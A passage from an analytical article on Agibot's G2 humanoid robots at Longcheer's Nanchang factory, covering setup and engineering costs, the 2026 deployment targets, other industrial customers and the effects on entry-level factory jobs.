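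The maintenance figure is the weakest of these assumptions. People in the industry told 证券时报 that a robot would have to run for more than 10,000 hours before a factory could judge its long-term stability and upkeep. The longest-serving robot at Longcheer had worked nearly 3,000 hours by the summer, according to 钛媒体. At 11 hours a day, six days a week, 10,000 hours would take almost three years.

### Spreading the cost over changing orders

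Zhang Long argues that robots could change the cost structure of contract manufacturing, where gross margins are mostly between 6 and 10%. Longcheer's managers don't base their case for the robots on replacing eight people.

A contract manufacturer has to recover the cost of its equipment before the product it makes is discontinued. An industry insider told 证券时报 that products used to change every two or three years but now change about every six months. The first order is often the largest, and the equipment cost per unit rises as volumes fall. A robot that can move to the next product can recover its cost over its whole working life, rather than the six months or so available to a machine that works on only one product.

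Robots could also help a plant handle fluctuating orders. Zhang Long told 朱 that engineers can train a robot away from the line and send the new skill to the others through the cloud, and that the factory can move robots to different jobs when orders change. He would use mostly robots when orders are low and a mix of robots and people when orders peak.

Using a robot for several jobs makes financial sense because it costs nearly the same whether it works or not, while a factory can hire people for just a few busy months. It may also make up for the weak payback from one job, since the robot could do useful work elsewhere in the plant when it would otherwise stand idle.

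But the argument requires the robots to switch jobs cheaply, and the speaker-fitting work announced in November is the only published example at Longcheer. IT之家's report on it doesn't give the cost of preparing the robots for the new job. Zhang Long himself said that robot arms are still the best choice for a single process, and 证券时报's reporter saw arms on Longcheer's phone lines working faster than the G2s.

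### The cost of the next robot and the next task

Agibot has published several set-up times that look inconsistent until one separates the work they cover:

| Work | Time | Who supplied the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the June level of performance | nearly 10 months | 证券时报, from its factory visit |
| First robot, from arrival to full integration | four months | Agibot, and Li Long of Longcheer |
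| Second robot | one week | Agibot, through Leitech |
| Later workstations | one to two weeks | Yao Maoqing of Agibot |
| Production line integration | within 36 hours | AGIBOT |
| Retraining for a product change | up to four hours | Agibot, through Leitech |

Most of the first robot's four months went into making it fast enough. In early December, according to 钛媒体, a G2 needed 58 seconds to load and unload, six to seven times as long as a person, and Zhang Long told Agibot's team that this was too slow. The team moved its laboratory from Shanghai to the Nanchang workshop. Engineers from both companies went through the sequence one movement at a time, working out when the robot should turn its waist or extend its arm and which movements could overlap. A month later the robot took 27 seconds, and around the Spring Festival in February it took 22.

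The second robot needed only a week because it could use the same sequence. The 36 hours presumably cover connecting the robot to the line, physically and in software, after engineers have solved the harder problems. The four-hour figure applies when only the tablet changes.

Longcheer's customers must also approve a robot before it can start work. The factory has to give them data on the robot's grip force, its stability and its effect on the product, and they decide whether the results are good enough. 证券时报 reports that this makes validation slow. None of Agibot's figures lists this approval separately, and a customer could presumably ask for it again when a new product arrives.

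A rough calculation shows why the number of robots matters. If five engineers, at 30,000 yuan a month each, spend four months on the first robot, their work costs 600,000 yuan, three times the price of a 200,000-yuan robot. If each later robot takes two engineers one week, installing it costs about 15,000 yuan.

| Robots and jobs | Average engineering cost per robot |
|---|---|
| 8 robots, one job | about 88,000 yuan |
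| 100 robots, one job | about 21,000 yuan |
| 100 robots, ten jobs | about 74,000 yuan |

The last row assumes that each new job takes as long as the first, which is probably too pessimistic because engineers can reuse the robot's communication software and their own experience. But Li Long said that engineers still have to train the robots for every process, so a new job will still cost more than adding another robot to an existing one. Agibot can expand quickly and cheaply to more test stations like those in Nanchang, but expanding to many different jobs will be slower.

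Product changes take little time by comparison. If a tablet stays in production for six months at June's hours, a four-hour change uses less than 0.3% of the working time.

### The 2026 targets

Agibot and Longcheer made several promises about how quickly the robots would spread, and they differ in what they count:

| Target | Who gave it | Public evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 robots by the third quarter | AGIBOT in April, without saying where | No announcement that Agibot reached it |
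| 100 robots at Longcheer in the third quarter, out of nearly 1,000 planned | Li Long, through Leitech | Eight in June, one more delivered on June 28, "several" in November |
| About 1,000 robots in factories in 2026 | Ai Wen in June | Dozens at one customer and smaller numbers at others |
| More than 1,000 in factories, logistics and commercial services by the end of 2026 | Agibot, through Zhang | No published total |
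| About 10,000 in industry in 2027 | Ai Wen in June | Not yet due |

Agibot handed over its 15,000th robot, the ninth at Longcheer, at the plant on the last day of the livestream, according to 东方财富网's *智元第15000台通用人形机器人量产下线* (2026). No exact count has been published since. Song, reporting on the installation on November 28 with information from Agibot, mentioned only "several" G2s on the tablet line.

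Longcheer probably missed the target of 100 robots, as Agibot appears not to have announced a 100th robot there. Agibot publicized its 10,000th, 15,000th and 20,000th robots and announced the speaker job at Longcheer in November, so it would have had strong reason to announce that milestone too. The lack of an announcement isn't proof, though, since Longcheer may have installed robots on lines for clients who want secrecy.

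Agibot could still reach 1,000 robots by the end of December, particularly if it counts those in shops and other commercial sites. The installations it has made public might add up to 200, if the Fulin car-parts plant has received all of the nearly 100 wheeled robots in its August 2025 deal. The others are dozens of G2s at Lens Technology and nine at Longcheer.

Yao Maoqing expected Agibot to ship 40,000 to 50,000 robots in 2026, according to China Daily, so the target of 1,000 factory robots would be only 2 to 2.5% of the total. The share is also small in the wider market. Industry and logistics took only 4% of the embodied robots shipped in China in 2025, according to figures from the consultancy 新战略咨询 cited by 钛媒体. The same article concluded in August that Agibot's factory work still consisted mainly of pilots rather than volume purchases.

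### Lens, JCET and the car plants

Lens Technology is the most important new customer for judging whether the Nanchang work can spread, because the job is nearly the same. G2s are meant to load and unload phones at test stations, including stations for antennas and cameras. On November 24, Gasgoo described the deployment of dozens of robots as planned and said there was no long-term operating data. Four days later, Song reported that dozens were already in place. Agibot may have installed them by then, or its account may have been premature. Either way, Lens is the first publicly known customer to take more G2s for this job than Longcheer had in June.

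The chip packaging and testing company JCET is at an earlier stage. According to Song, its automotive electronics plant in Shanghai has connected a first batch of G2s to a chip-testing line and completed a trial run. Chips are smaller than tablets and easier to damage, so success there would show that the method works with quite different objects. The report doesn't give the number of robots or any results.

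In March, before the June broadcast, Agibot's robots began work on the battery line for the Buick Electra E7 at a car plant run by SAIC-GM, the joint venture between the Chinese carmaker SAIC and General Motors. Zhang reports a positioning accuracy of 0.1 mm but does not give the number of robots or the cost.

More detailed results come from a plant of the car-parts maker Joyson, where a G2 had been working since late 2025. According to Gasgoo, the automation company Junpu Intelligent reported an average cycle of 15.28 seconds, compared with 18 seconds on the line before. This is one of the few published cases of a G2 working faster than the line it joined. But the robot's success rate was about 99%, below the 99.5% minimum that 证券时报 gives for consumer electronics. A robot with these results might therefore be fast enough for Longcheer but not reliable enough.

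Other Chinese companies are also bringing robots into factories. 钛媒体 reports that robots from 银河通用 (Galbot) worked around the clock for more than three months on a line at the battery maker CATL. The robot company 智平方 plans to install more than 1,000 machines at the display maker HKC over three years, and the sewing-machine maker Jack Technology has signed for 2,000 robots designed for clothing work, according to 证券时报. Like the Longcheer order, most of these large deployments are still plans. They show that manufacturers are interested, but are little evidence that the robots pay for themselves.

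### The inspection workers in Nanchang

证券时报 reports, without naming a source, that the eight people who used to load the test machines moved to other jobs. The article doesn't describe the new jobs or their pay, and no account of the run includes an interview with any of the eight.

Even if all eight stayed employed, the plant has fewer jobs for people than it would otherwise have. High staff turnover makes this hard to see. Zhang Long said that young workers typically stay about three months, or six at most, and that most of the workforce has changed by the end of the year. At that rate, a factory has to hire two to four people a year to keep one position filled. When a robot takes the position, the factory can stop hiring for it without dismissing anyone.

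The effect on people looking for work can therefore be larger than the effect on current staff. If Longcheer installed 1,000 robots and each replaced one worker, it would need 2,000 to 4,000 fewer entry-level hires a year at the turnover Zhang Long describes. The robots also create jobs for algorithm engineers and maintenance technicians, but a 20-year-old who would have spent a few months on the line can't readily take one.

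Zhang Long's plan for handling changes in orders could also make the remaining jobs less secure, if robots do the steady work and people come in for the peaks. A factory could employ almost as many people in its busiest month as before but far fewer over the year.

### Labor shortages and job losses

Employers argue that they are automating work that people don't want. Zhang Long said that it is hard to keep young people in repetitive, intense line work, and that the plant has to recruit large numbers of workers every year. Yao Maoqing said that turnover also adds training costs and causes quality problems, according to China Daily. Robots can stop unexpectedly, but Yao said they don't have moods or take unplanned days off.

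Longcheer is also under financial pressure. Its revenue fell 19% in the first quarter of 2026 and its net profit fell 90%, to about 15 million yuan, 证券时报 reported in May. A company in that position has a strong reason to cut labor costs but little money for machines that take five years to pay back.

National figures support part of the employers' case. China's National Bureau of Statistics reported that the population aged 16 to 59 fell by nearly 7 million in 2024, to about 858 million. The number of potential factory workers will keep shrinking for years because too few children have been born to replace those who retire. Over the long run, China can use more robots without necessarily increasing unemployment.

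But the bureau also put unemployment among people aged 16 to 24, excluding students, at 18.9% in August 2025. Factories can still have trouble recruiting if those young people don't want the jobs on offer, live elsewhere or are qualified for something else. The pay of 6,000 to 7,000 yuan a month and the working day of 8 a.m. to 7 p.m. at least partly explain the high turnover. An employer could raise wages or shorten shifts instead of buying robots, but is less likely to do so if robots are cheaper.

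Few jobs are at stake for now. Chinese manufacturers employ roughly 100 million people, so even Ai Wen's target of 10,000 industrial robots in 2027 would equal about 0.01% of their jobs at one worker per robot. Ordinary changes in orders affect far more workers than that every month. The effect could grow if the robots become clearly cheaper than people, because a factory that now hesitates over eight robots would then have reason to buy them for every similar station. If a robot costs 200,000 yuan and replaces one worker, it already pays for itself quickly enough to interest many manufacturers. They still need the actual price, the hours of engineering support and a few years of maintenance bills to know whether those assumptions hold.
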